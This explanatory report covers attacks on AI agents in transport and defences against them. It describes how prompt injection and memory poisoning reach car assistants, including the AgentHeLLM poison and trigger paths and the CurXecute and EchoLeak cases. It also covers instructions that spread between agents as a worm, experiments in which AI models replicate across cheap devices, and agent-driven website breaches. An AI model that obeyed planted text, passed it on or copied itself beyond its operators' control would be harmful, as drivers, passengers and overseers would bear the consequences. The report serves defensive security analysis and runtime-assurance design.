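| Life and bodily health | The assistant gets stuck in a loop and bombards the driver with questions on a motorway. |
| Mental and emotional well-being | A partner's agent sends a false warning that the engine is about to fail. |
| Privacy and personal data | A planted rule sends the car's location to an outsider whenever the temperature exceeds 25 °C. |
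| Knowledge, thought and belief | Poisoned reference documents lead the assistant to recommend unsafe routes. |
| Material and economic resources | A planted rule runs the air conditioning or heating at full power and drains an electric car's battery. |
| Reputation and dignity | The assistant announces a psychiatrist's appointment in front of the driver's colleagues. |
| Social relationships and trust | The assistant asks the driver's family for $10,000 in her name. |

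The psychiatrist example shows the advantage of starting from people. The appointment is real and the assistant reads it correctly, so a search for faulty components might find nothing wrong.

The categories overlap, since a driver who believes her engine is failing may brake suddenly and cause a crash. They also cover only the people in the car, whom the paper treats as the "epicenter" of harm, while it treats other victims mainly as people affected later. This works well for a car with a driver but less well for an empty delivery vehicle, where the first person hurt may be a pedestrian.

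### How AgentHeLLM maps an attack

To find the ways of causing these harms, an engineer draws the system as a graph. Some of its points are actors, such as the driver, the car's assistant and a partner's agent. The others are data stores, such as a mailbox, a calendar or the assistant's memory. Four kinds of link connect them:

- Read: an actor takes information from a data store.
- Write: an actor puts information into a data store.
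- Communicate: an actor starts a conversation with another actor.
- Respond: an actor replies in a conversation that the other actor started.

People count as actors, so an attacker can reach the assistant through the driver. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker uses a manipulated WhatsApp message to persuade the driver to give the assistant a harmful command.

If a partner service's agent, such as a restaurant's, can reply to the assistant but can't start a conversation, an attacker who controls it can't contact the car until the assistant asks for a booking.

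AgentHeLLM also distinguishes two routes through the graph. The poison path is how hostile content reaches the victim, and the trigger path is how the attacker gets the victim to read it. CurXecute, a vulnerability in the coding tool Cursor, involved both. The attacker posted hostile text in a public Slack channel, where it had no effect until a user asked the agent a harmless question about that channel. EchoLeak worked the same way, with an email in place of the Slack post.

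Both kinds of path are chains of links, and they differ only in purpose. An attack can therefore contain a smaller attack whose only purpose is to make someone open a message.

Each step of an attack has a cost:

cost of a step = cost of passing on the poison + cost of opening a channel + cost of getting the poison read

Every step includes the first cost. The second cost is zero if the two actors are already communicating, and the third applies only when the attacker has put poisoned data in a data store.

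A software tool searches the graph at two levels for low-cost attacks. The upper level looks for poison paths with A*, a standard method that keeps extending the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. When a step needs a trigger, the upper level starts a lower-level search for the shortest chain of actions that would provide it. This search tries every single action, then every chain of two, and so on. The shortest chain also has the lowest cost because all trigger actions cost the same. The tool then ranks the attacks by cost. It allows loops, such as an assistant saving hostile text and later reading it back, but uses a cost limit to stop them from running forever.

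### A small graph worked by hand

Suppose an attacker wants a driver to hear a false warning that her engine is about to fail. The graph has four points: the attacker, the mailbox, the assistant and the driver. The attacker can send an email to the mailbox and a text message to the driver's phone. The assistant can read the mailbox, and either the assistant or the driver can start a conversation with the other.

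One version of the assistant checks the mailbox automatically, and the other reads it only when the driver asks. To keep the sums simple, every action here counts as one unit, including when the assistant reads the mailbox.

| Action | Automatic checking | Reading on request |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker emails the false warning | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker texts the driver that an important email is waiting | – | 1 |
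| Driver asks the assistant to read it | – | 1 |
| Assistant reads the mailbox | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant passes the warning to the driver | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

In both versions, the poison passes from the attacker to the mailbox, then to the assistant and the driver. The two extra units come from the trigger path, which runs from the attacker to the driver and then to the assistant.

The final action also differs slightly, because the automatic assistant has to start a conversation, while the other only has to answer the driver. If the carmaker didn't let the assistant speak first, the attacker would need to get the driver to speak first in both versions, and both totals would be five.

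Reading mail only on request is not necessarily much safer, despite the higher cost AgentHeLLM assigns to the attack. The attacker could skip the text message and wait for the driver to ask for her mail, which she may do every morning. AgentHeLLM's costs don't include the probability that she will ask. AgentHeLLM also treats all links as equally easy to exploit, although some models resist prompt injection better than others.

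The paper contradicts itself on periodic polling, which it lists as a limitation of the tool even though its description of the cost rule covers an assistant that polls for new email. The tool assumes a fixed set of agents, but an assistant that uses A2A can discover new partners by reading their agent cards.

AgentHeLLM is therefore best seen as a way to suggest attack paths for an engineer to examine. The paper doesn't compare the suggested paths with real attacks and leaves tests on production systems to future work. There is no evidence yet that the tool can predict what attackers will do, or that they prefer the paths it ranks as easiest.

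### Hostile text that spreads between agents

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Text can spread in a similar way if each agent that reads it also saves it and passes it on. Zha and Wang (2026) demonstrated this on three open-source agent frameworks in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. They don't name the frameworks because the developers are still fixing the problem.

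The attacker places instructions where an agent will read them, such as in a shared chat channel. The agent writes the instructions, or a version of them, into one of its own files. Many agents have a file of pending tasks that they reread on a schedule, and the next reading brings the instructions back into the model's context window. The agent then posts a message containing the instructions to a shared channel, where another agent reads it and the process starts again. The attacker doesn't have to break into any computer, because each agent uses only permissions it already has.

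Agents often summarise or reword messages before passing them on, which could remove the hostile instructions. Zha and Wang therefore used language models to search for wording that would still work after such changes. In their test system, the text made three hops between different frameworks without any human action after the initial message.

Zha and Wang also found 31 places where the three frameworks save text that later returns to the model. In 26 of them, the text returns in the part of the input that normally contains the user's request. The models obeyed hostile text more often there than when it appeared in the developer's standing instructions, apparently because they treat the user's part as a direct command and the rest as background. Zha and Wang report obedience only as "high" or "lower", without rates. They also withheld the hostile text and the names of the frameworks, which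 is responsible but makes the results hard to check.

These were office-style agents that use messaging channels, and no vehicle took part. A car's assistant could spread such text only if it saved what partners wrote, reread it unprompted and sent text to other agents. A partner service may be a more plausible spreader. A charging company's agent might deal with thousands of cars, so hostile text in its memory could reach all of them even if the cars never contacted each other. Agents that share a channel in a port or a fleet control centre would be closer to what Zha and Wang tested, but both this example and the charging one are conjecture.

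### Models that copy themselves between devices

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine. Conventional worms such as WannaCry exploit vulnerabilities that their makers chose in advance, so owners can stop them by patching those vulnerabilities. The language model runs on machines that the new worm has already taken over. The worm spread from machine to machine on a test network of Linux and Windows computers and smaller connected devices.

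In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported experiments on whether an AI model could spread across cheap household devices. The press coverage sometimes ran separate experiments together. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the company tested three abilities:

- Running on weak hardware: Anthropic's researchers ran one model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 100-token answer would take more than four minutes.
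- Setting itself up: a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.
- Spreading: GLM-5.2, a very large model, spread an AI system across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

In the last experiment, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device rather than copying itself. None of the other openly available models in the test could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* misleadingly describes GLM-5.2 as "copying itself over", but adds that the researchers had left the devices without password protection, which made the break-in much easier than it would be on a well-secured device.

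Scripps News also reports a test in which copies of an AI inherited notes from earlier attempts. Their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Similarly, in the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, later agents found instructions that an earlier one had left online.

Anthropic thinks small models could match GLM-5.2 before 2027, Scripps News reports. This forecast is based on past progress. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, the company stressed that it hadn't shown an autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

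In Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior*, Giuseppe Serio of Upstream points out that nobody at Anthropic demonstrated such an attack on real vehicles or robots. A worm would still need a way into the car, permission to run software there and a route to the next car. Even then, it might not be able to steer or brake, because separate controllers often handle those functions. Serio thinks it could still use up computing power the car needs to detect obstacles, which could delay the car's decisions or stop it working. Upstream gains from alarm about such threats, which makes his caution more credible.

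A worm that carried its own model would also be conspicuous. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists multi-gigabyte transfers to newly infected devices among the traces it would leave. A carmaker might notice such transfers between cars, since large software updates normally come from its own servers. Removing the worm could be harder than finding it, because the operator can't safely switch off a moving vehicle. Serio recommends first limiting the infected vehicle's communication and bringing it to a safe stop.

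### Attackers who use agents

Criminals already use AI agents to break into websites. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, an October 2026 Reuters story republished by NDTV, describes a campaign that one person began on 25 September. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered it while looking for accidentally exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents. The attacker's copy was open to the internet, so Fagerland could watch the agents work.

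The attacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, which outlined some preferred methods. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at over 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland said running the models cost about $5,000, or $50 per breached company, but TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that this is an estimate. The attacker seems to have used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model, but this is also hard to confirm.

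The victims included the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, but the campaign concerned websites. Nothing in Reuters's account suggests that the agents reached a tractor, an engine or a system that controls one. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and Cummins said it was investigating a report about a site run by an outside supplier. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker had taken overall.

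People seem to be doing a smaller share of such work. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) reported Anthropic's disclosure in August 2025 that a hacker had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations. Three months later, the company described a spying operation in which people did as little as 10 to 20% of the work, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025). Fagerland said he had assumed hacking agents would need at least some supervision until he saw this campaign. The cases differ too much to measure a trend, and each account depends on what one company could observe.

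Website attacks still matter for vehicles, because Curry reached Subaru's cars through an employee website. In one case Fagerland watched, the agents searched much as Curry had. After finding no weakness in a large company's public application, they searched for connected systems, discovered a control panel and reported that they had got its server to run their commands. An agent might therefore find a flaw like Subaru's, and at about $50 per success an attacker could afford to try many companies. But the sites in this campaign were mainly online shops, and there is no public evidence that agents have found such a flaw at a carmaker.

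### Attack plans for known vehicle hacks

An attacker trying to get from a car's internet connection to its brakes would need a plan for crossing the layers in between. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee et al., 2026) tests how well language models can draw up such plans. The tool is meant for defenders assessing a vehicle's risks, but the results also indicate how much help an attacker could expect.

Pi and colleagues tested eight AI models on four published car hacks, of a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz A-Class, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. For each hack, they gave the models a description of the car's electronics without its make or name, along with material from a database of 12,786 known software flaws and 140 incident reports. They had removed that hack from the database. Each model then drew an attack graph, a diagram of the steps from the attacker's entry point to the final harm. The models tried each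 car ten times, producing 320 graphs.

Another language model scored each graph for feasibility by comparing it with the published hack. Once a step failed, all later steps scored zero, because an attacker who can't complete one step can't carry out the next. The three proprietary models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, averaged 59.0, and the five models with openly available weights averaged 39.2. Pi and colleagues report the scores out of 100, but the components they describe add up to at most 90.

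The eight models averaged 66.4 for the BMW and 33.9 for the Jeep. The BMW hack mostly used general patterns, such as entry through a USB port, while the Jeep hack depended on details specific to that car. The hardest part of the Jeep plan was crossing from the entertainment system to the network that controls the car. Claude managed this in five of ten attempts and Gemini in four, but the other models never did.

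The same pattern appeared across all four cars. The models gave at least a partly valid way into the vehicle in 95% of cases, but at least a partly valid way to run the attacker's code once inside in only 15%. Running the code usually requires reverse-engineering the software. Pi and colleagues also report 98.8% for the final effect on the vehicle. That is hard to reconcile with their own Jeep results, in which the braking and engine step failed in 13 of the 30 attempts by the three proprietary models.

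About 77% of the graphs also contained at least one made-up software flaw, communication protocol or other element. An expert would have to check every step, and an attacker without expertise could waste a lot of time on false leads.

The database made no measurable difference: the average score was 46.6 with it and 47.8 without it. Pi and colleagues still conclude that the quality of the database matters most, which this comparison doesn't support. The models may have relied on what they learned in training, which could include the famous hacks. Even with the car's name removed, a model might still recognise the Jeep by its electronics. If so, the scores overstate how well the models would do on a car that nobody has hacked.

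Claude 4.5 Sonnet was both the judge and the highest-scoring model. Pi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini rescore two of the four cases, and their scores broadly agreed with Claude's, so bias in Claude's scoring probably doesn't explain the main results. All four cars had electronics from 2014 to 2018, and newer designs often have stronger protection.

GARAGE may also understate what an attacker could do with an agent. Its models could not test the plans they wrote. The agents in the Reuters case spent about a day on each successful break-in, trying one method after another on a live site. Such trial and error could correct the steps that GARAGE's models got wrong. It is easy on a website but much harder on a car's internal electronics, because the attacker would usually need the car itself or the same parts on a workbench.

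## False data from roads and traffic systems, and agents in air, rail and sea transport

An attacker who can't break into a vehicle's agent or insert instructions into its input may still be able to give it false information about the road. The agent then reasons correctly from a wrong premise. Eslami and Yu write that false data can enter through the sensors, the V2X messages, the software that combines them, and the car's own reports of its speed and braking.

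### How false data reaches an intact agent

An agent that plans driving usually works from a short summary instead of raw sensor readings. The summary might state that the car is on the ring road, the limit is 80 km/h and traffic is light, but not how the software determined this.

Suppose an attacker forges satellite navigation signals so that the car's calculated position moves 30 metres sideways, onto a service road. The map correctly lists a limit of 40 km/h for the service road, so the summary gives that limit and the agent proposes 40 km/h on a road where other traffic is moving at 80 km/h. The agent's reasoning is sound, and the safety check has no rule against driving slowly. A camera that reads speed signs could expose the error, but only if the software compares its readings with the limit from the map.

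False data can also come from inside the car. An attacker with access to the internal network could falsify braking reports, and the agent might then switch to a cautious driving mode meant for a faulty car. Eslami and Yu identified this attack by analysis and did not test it.

A language model can also draw a wrong conclusion that a simpler program would not. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, false lidar readings showed obstacles close to the robot in most directions but left the path ahead clear. The model stopped the robot in all 30 trials, apparently because it treated the robot as surrounded. A program that checked only the path ahead would have kept the robot moving. Stopping is usually harmless for a small robot, but a vehicle that stops on a motorway can cause a crash.

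*Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) found that small, plausible changes to input data could also mislead language models that predict where nearby vehicles will go. It described research on such attacks as still limited.

### What V2X certificates prevent

A false roadside message can come from an impostor, such as a hidden transmitter posing as the road authority, or from a genuine sender, such as a roadside unit that an attacker has taken over or a car whose sensors have been spoofed. The agent receives the same false message in either case, but certificates block only messages from impostors.

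North America's V2X system gives each enrolled vehicle a set of short-lived certificates. The vehicle signs every message, and receivers check the signature before acting on the message. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), this blocks senders that never enrolled, while expiry dates and timestamps let receivers detect old messages that have been recorded and replayed. *SECREDAS* (2023), a paper on secure automated driving, explains that a certificate also limits the kinds of information its holder may share. Receivers that check these limits should therefore reject a speed limit sent by an ordinary car instead of the road authority.

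A signature can't prove that a message is true. *SECREDAS* describes an attack in which a car's radio unit receives false values from elsewhere in the vehicle and signs them with its valid certificate. A compromised sender with the right permissions could advertise false speed limits, road works or lane layouts.

| Situation | Do certificates stop it? |
|---|---|
| A transmitter without a certificate sends a false warning | Yes |
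| An attacker replays an old genuine message | Usually, through the timestamp or expiry date |
| A private car announces a new speed limit | Yes, if receivers check its permissions |
| A compromised roadside unit announces a false limit | No |
| A genuine car reports a false position because its navigation signal was forged | No |

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes how the credential system is designed to handle dishonest members. Vehicles report suspicious messages to a central authority, which investigates and tells the other participants which certificates to stop trusting. This can remove a persistent attacker, but too late for cars that have already reacted to the false messages.

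False messages can also affect vehicles that never receive them. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) combined the traffic simulator SUMO with a simulated radio network and built 76 types of attack, including false positions, ghost vehicles and invented emergency braking. Their hour-long scenario had 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and another 150 could change speed in response to messages. All nine groups of attacks led to requests to change speed.

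In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then broadcast its new movement, and that broadcast influenced a second vehicle. Because the broadcast was accurate, even a perfect detector of false messages would have accepted it.

The simulation can't show how often this would happen on a real road. One vehicle in five was an attacker, which is far more than a city is likely to have. Gaber and colleagues also switched off message security, and they disabled SUMO's check for a safe following speed while a vehicle was acting on commands based on messages. The vehicles ran conventional safety applications, not AI agents.

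### The false speed limit

In a second case study, again using Llama 3.1, Eslami and Yu gave their Driving Strategy Agent a false roadside notice that maintenance work had lowered the speed limit. They tested it on a highway, an arterial road, a ring road and a residential street. The target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h in one of the faster settings, from 90 to 54 km/h in another, and from 45 to 9 km/h on the residential street. As in their memory poisoning test, the lower speeds passed the safety check.

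The test shows that a false notice can pass through the whole design without being stopped. It doesn't show that the agent made the car more vulnerable. A simple navigation program would also apply a lower limit from a trusted source, and Eslami and Yu didn't test one for comparison. They also don't report how many times they ran each scenario.

The speeds of 90, 54, 45, 36 and 9 km/h are each 90% of a round number (100, 60, 50, 40 and 10), so the model may have behaved much like a simple program, aiming slightly below whatever limit it received. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't give the full wording of the notices. Its one example, a cut from 80 to 40 km/h, fits the drop to 36 km/h but not the other speeds.

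In the residential street case, Eslami and Yu write that the attacker embedded seemingly harmless "community initiatives" in the description of the road. If that description also stated a limit of 10 km/h, a navigation program would have slowed down too. If it only mentioned the initiatives, the agent inferred the very low speed itself, and a navigation program would have ignored the text.

This ability to use free text is probably the main thing an agent adds. A conventional program reads the speed limit from a numerical field and skips any comments. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) lists several places where comments could reach a language model, including hazard warnings, roadside advisories and maintenance notices. An insider with valid credentials could write hostile text there, and the signature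 would still be correct.

Dewangan and Msahli note that language models aren't yet part of safety-critical control in V2X systems. The attack success rates they report are unusable because they write in one passage that all the unprotected models accept 0.6% of the attacks, but in another that two of those models accept more than 40% in the same test.

An agent may also act on the reason given for a restriction. If an attacker sends a one-sentence notice falsely stating that a speed limit has been lowered because a bridge is damaged, a navigation program lowers the speed for that stretch. An agent might instead avoid the bridge, tell the passenger that it is unsafe and pass the warning to other agents.

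A false notice may also affect an agent after it expires. A navigation program can drop a temporary limit when the message expires, but an agent might save a note about maintenance on the ring road and drive slowly there the following week. Eslami and Yu warn that false signals can have a lasting influence if the vehicle logs them or adds them to its record of preferences. The attack then becomes memory poisoning, like the 45 km/h note in their first test.

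Neither case study measured these effects. A better test would give the same false notice to an agent and a conventional program, once as a number and once as text, and then check both again after the notice expired.

### Agents that direct many vehicles

A traffic signal controller makes decisions for every car at a junction, and a dispatcher may direct hundreds of vans. An attacker who feeds false data to either one can affect all those vehicles without having to deceive each of them. A driver waiting at a red light can't tell that the signal is responding to false data about a queue on another road.

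A single agent could control many parts of a transport system. *TrafficClaw* (2026) presents one language-model agent that manages traffic signals, taxi dispatch, motorway entry ramps, speed limits, and bus and subway schedules in simulation. If such an agent used one false traffic count for several of these tasks, it could send taxis to the wrong district and change the signals on the way there.

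Other designs give the model less authority. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) adds a language model to a conventional signal controller to handle unforeseen incidents, and argues that direct control by a language model could be too slow and unreliable. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), the model assesses signal changes that another program proposes, and a safety filter checks its recommendations before they take effect.

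Few of these systems have been used outside a simulator. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 systems for driving, traffic control, planning and related tasks. Only one had undergone a controlled real-world test, none was in sustained routine use, and none had substantial evidence about robustness and failure.

There appears to be no published attack on a traffic-signal controller that uses a language model. The closest experiment involved a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, trained the controller in the traffic simulator SUMO on a model of a real junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller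 chose one of eight signal settings based on radio reports of the queue in each lane and how long the first car in that lane had waited.

The attacker could add fake vehicles to the queues on one approach road. They could see which signal setting was active, but they knew nothing about traffic on the other roads and had no access to the controller's software. Waiting times rose steeply:

| Signal control | Average wait |
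|---|---|
| Learned controller, no attack | 5.3 s |
| Learned controller, 10 fake vehicles per lane | 15.4 s |
| Learned controller, 20 fake vehicles per lane | 27.2 s |
| Fixed timing, no attack | 38.9 s |

With ten fake vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's own road fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other three roads it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. Someone could therefore use the attack just to get more green lights.

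The attack in the table used a second model that the attacker had trained to imitate the controller, but a simpler attack worked at least as well. Reporting the largest allowed queue every time produced average waits of 17.5 and 28.4 seconds, so keeping the controller's design secret would offer little protection. Random exaggeration was less effective, with average waits of 9.8 and 16.2 seconds.

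But even during the stronger attack, drivers waited less on average than with fixed timing and no attack. A better fixed plan might narrow that gap, but on these figures a city wouldn't make its signals safer by returning to fixed timing. The controller in the table was also easier to mislead than most. When Saleh and colleagues repeated the weaker attack on five separately trained controllers, the average wait was 11.9 seconds.

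The harm in this test was delay. False reports could not give two crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time, because none of the eight signal settings allowed it. Delay can still be serious, for example if it holds up an ambulance.

The attacker needs either a compromised device that reports the queue or several fake vehicle identities. Saleh and colleagues don't claim that one authenticated car could pass as ten. They tested only one junction, so it is unclear whether neighbouring signals would absorb the delay or spread it.

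Attackers can also interfere with signal controllers without using radio reports. *MDRC* (2026), which proposes a way to reconstruct traffic conditions from corrupted data, considers attackers who add noise to a controller's input, damage or jam its sensors, or probe it to find the most harmful error. If a language-model controller read incident reports, an attacker could invent a burst water main instead of a queue. The model might, however, recognise that a long queue at three in the morning is implausible, which the Cologne controller had no means of doing.

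Fleet dispatch depends even more on shared information. If a delivery company's agent receives a false report that a depot has flooded, it could redirect every van due there, and each driver would receive a genuine instruction from the company. The damage depends on how many vans rely on that report and how soon someone phones the depot to check.

Robotaxi companies employ people who remotely advise cars that get stuck. If an agent took over part of this work, a false entry about a blocked street could affect the advice it gives every car in the area. Cars request this help when they can't resolve the situation themselves, so they have little ability to check the advice.

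### Aircraft and drones

Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and speed through ADS-B, a system that civil aviation authorities worldwide require. The messages are unencrypted and carry no proof of who sent them. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) explains that an attacker with an affordable radio can invent aircraft or alter the reported position of real ones. Air traffic is less protected in this respect than V2X, where certificates at least exclude unknown senders.

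Adding authentication would require significant changes to existing aircraft and traffic management systems, according to *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025), a survey of low-altitude air traffic. Authentication also wouldn't stop a genuine aircraft from broadcasting a wrong position if someone forged its satellite navigation signal.

Researchers have tried language models as air traffic control agents in simulation. An agent that relied on ADS-B would inherit these weaknesses. Controllers can often compare the broadcasts with radar, and a network of ground receivers can locate a signal's source from its arrival times. An agent could use the same checks if its developers gave it that data.

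The problem may be worse in the planned corridors for air taxis and drones, where many small aircraft would fly close together. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) warns that false identities could disrupt the separation between aircraft there, and notes that public trials of ADS-B at urban traffic densities are still limited. An agent managing a corridor might divert a stream of flights around an aircraft that didn't exist. There appears to be no published test of such an attack on an AI air traffic control agent.

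More evidence exists for agents that fly individual drones. Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), in *$\alpha^3$-SecBench*, gave more than 20 language models the role of drone controller in text-based missions. The attacks covered 175 types of threat, including forged satellite navigation. The models received indications of an attack as text, unlike the drones that were misled about landing spots by planted signs seen through a camera. The test measured whether a model raised an alert and whether it then took a cautious action such as hovering, landing or returning home.

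Many models recognised the attack but carried on:

| Model | Detected the attack | Responded safely |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 (chat version) | 99% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 18% |

The detection rates probably overstate the models' ability to detect attacks. The models received a list of symptoms and a hint about which part of the system was under attack and how. The scoring formula also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that always raised an alert would score well. The rates of safe response are more informative, because the models had effectively been told that something was wrong. Each model faced the same 100 missions, and Ferrag and colleagues excluded answers they couldn't parse.

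The definition of a safe response is also too simple for some attacks. Returning home is a sensible reaction to many faults, but a drone that receives a forged position may fly to the wrong place. Hovering can fail for the same reason if the drone uses satellite navigation to hold its position. A better score would depend on whether the chosen action relied on the data under attack.

### Trains and ships

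An AI agent could adjust railway timetables and reassign trains after a disruption. *TrafficClaw* includes subway scheduling, though only in simulation. Railway signalling normally keeps trains apart by fixed rules that don't depend on the timetable. If signalling stayed independent of the timetable, a false passenger count would be more likely to cause delays and crowded platforms than a collision.

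Some railways also use radio commands without verifying who sent them. In August 2023, people in Poland broadcast the tones of an emergency stop signal and halted about 20 trains. An agent that reorganised services afterwards would have received accurate reports of stationary trains, much like the second vehicle in Gaber and colleagues' simulation. Its new timetable could be reasonable and still spread the disruption to lines that the attackers never reached.

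Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System. Like ADS-B, it doesn't authenticate the sender. The position normally comes from satellite navigation, which attackers can forge. In 2017, receivers on at least 20 ships in the Black Sea showed them at an airport. An error that large is obvious to a crew and should be easy for software to reject. A gradual shift of a few hundred metres would be harder to notice far from the coast, where there are few landmarks to check the position against.

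A route-planning agent would have both weaknesses. A ship usually moves slowly enough for the crew to check a suspicious course against radar, but a port agent could spread an error to many ships before anyone checked it. If one ship falsely appeared to be hours away, the agent might give its berth to another and then rearrange the tugs, cranes and lorries booked for both.

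## Fixed safety limits outside the agent

An agent that trusts a forged speed limit or ship position can propose something harmful even if it reasons well. Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, with control software too complicated to prove correct. They let the complicated program propose commands and added a simpler program, which they could verify, to refuse those commands or take over. The safety check in Eslami and Yu's design follows the same idea.

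### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop this approach, explains it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can prove correct and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, under a timer, and may rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A short check then tests whether the items are in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the items. The result is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

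Vehicles are harder because software often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the vehicle unstable and accept other commands even though they may be wrong.

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented this design, called Simplex, as a way to upgrade factory and defence software while it was running. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the output that most of them agreed on. But an upgrade had no effect until most of the copies had it, and then a bug in it would make the whole system fail.

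Simplex has a complex controller, a safety controller and a decision module. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), which uses Simplex to protect a drone, describes most of the following cycle:

1. Both controllers receive the sensor data, and each calculates a command.
2. The decision module checks whether the complex controller's command would keep the system within its safe limits.
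3. If so, that command takes effect.
4. If not, the safety controller's command replaces it.
5. The complex controller can regain control once the system has recovered.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless software keeps moving its base. They invited audiences to insert bugs into the control software while it ran, and reported that the changes could improve the pendulum's control but not degrade it. They claimed that another prototype, which used three computers, could withstand even an attacker with full administrator rights on one of them.

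In a larger example, the Boeing 777 has two flight controllers. According to Sha, the normal one is new and complex, while the second uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second can handle.

### Taking over in time

Engineers use the term runtime assurance for Simplex and related methods that check a controller's commands during operation. The untrusted controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

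A system that enforces fixed safety limits has to act before the vehicle breaks one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. A car moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate b travels v²/2b before it stops. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), braking at 4 m/s², that is about 78 metres, so a check that triggers the brakes only when the wall is 60 metres away is too late.

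*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no rule, from recoverable states, from which the safety controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The recoverable states form the safety envelope that the decision module has to protect. Designers usually leave a margin inside this envelope because the vehicle keeps moving between checks. A car travelling at 25 m/s and checked ten times per second moves 2.5 metres between checks.

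Engineers can calculate the envelope in advance or have the vehicle continually simulate its escape manoeuvre as it drives. Calculating in advance saves computing time on the road, but becomes impractical for complicated systems and often produces an overcautious envelope. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, although its predictions become less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a real-time version for autonomous vehicles that calculates which positions the car could reach. If these overlap an obstacle or the positions another vehicle could reach, the safety controller takes over.

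This switching rule is still the difficult part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (October 2026) recommends Simplex for vehicles with limited computing power but says its success depends on a rule that is safe without giving up too much performance.

Runtime assurance suits AI agents because its safety proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works. A carmaker can replace the language model without repeating the proof. The proof also holds if an attacker takes over the agent through prompt injection, as long as the attacker can't tamper with the safety check or its data.

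### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of fixed safety rules for road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They concede that absolute safety is impossible, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS instead aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, under reasonable assumptions about what other drivers will do.

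Its simplest rule gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f))

- d is the gap from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
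- b_r is the least it will brake afterwards.
- b_f is the most the front car might brake.

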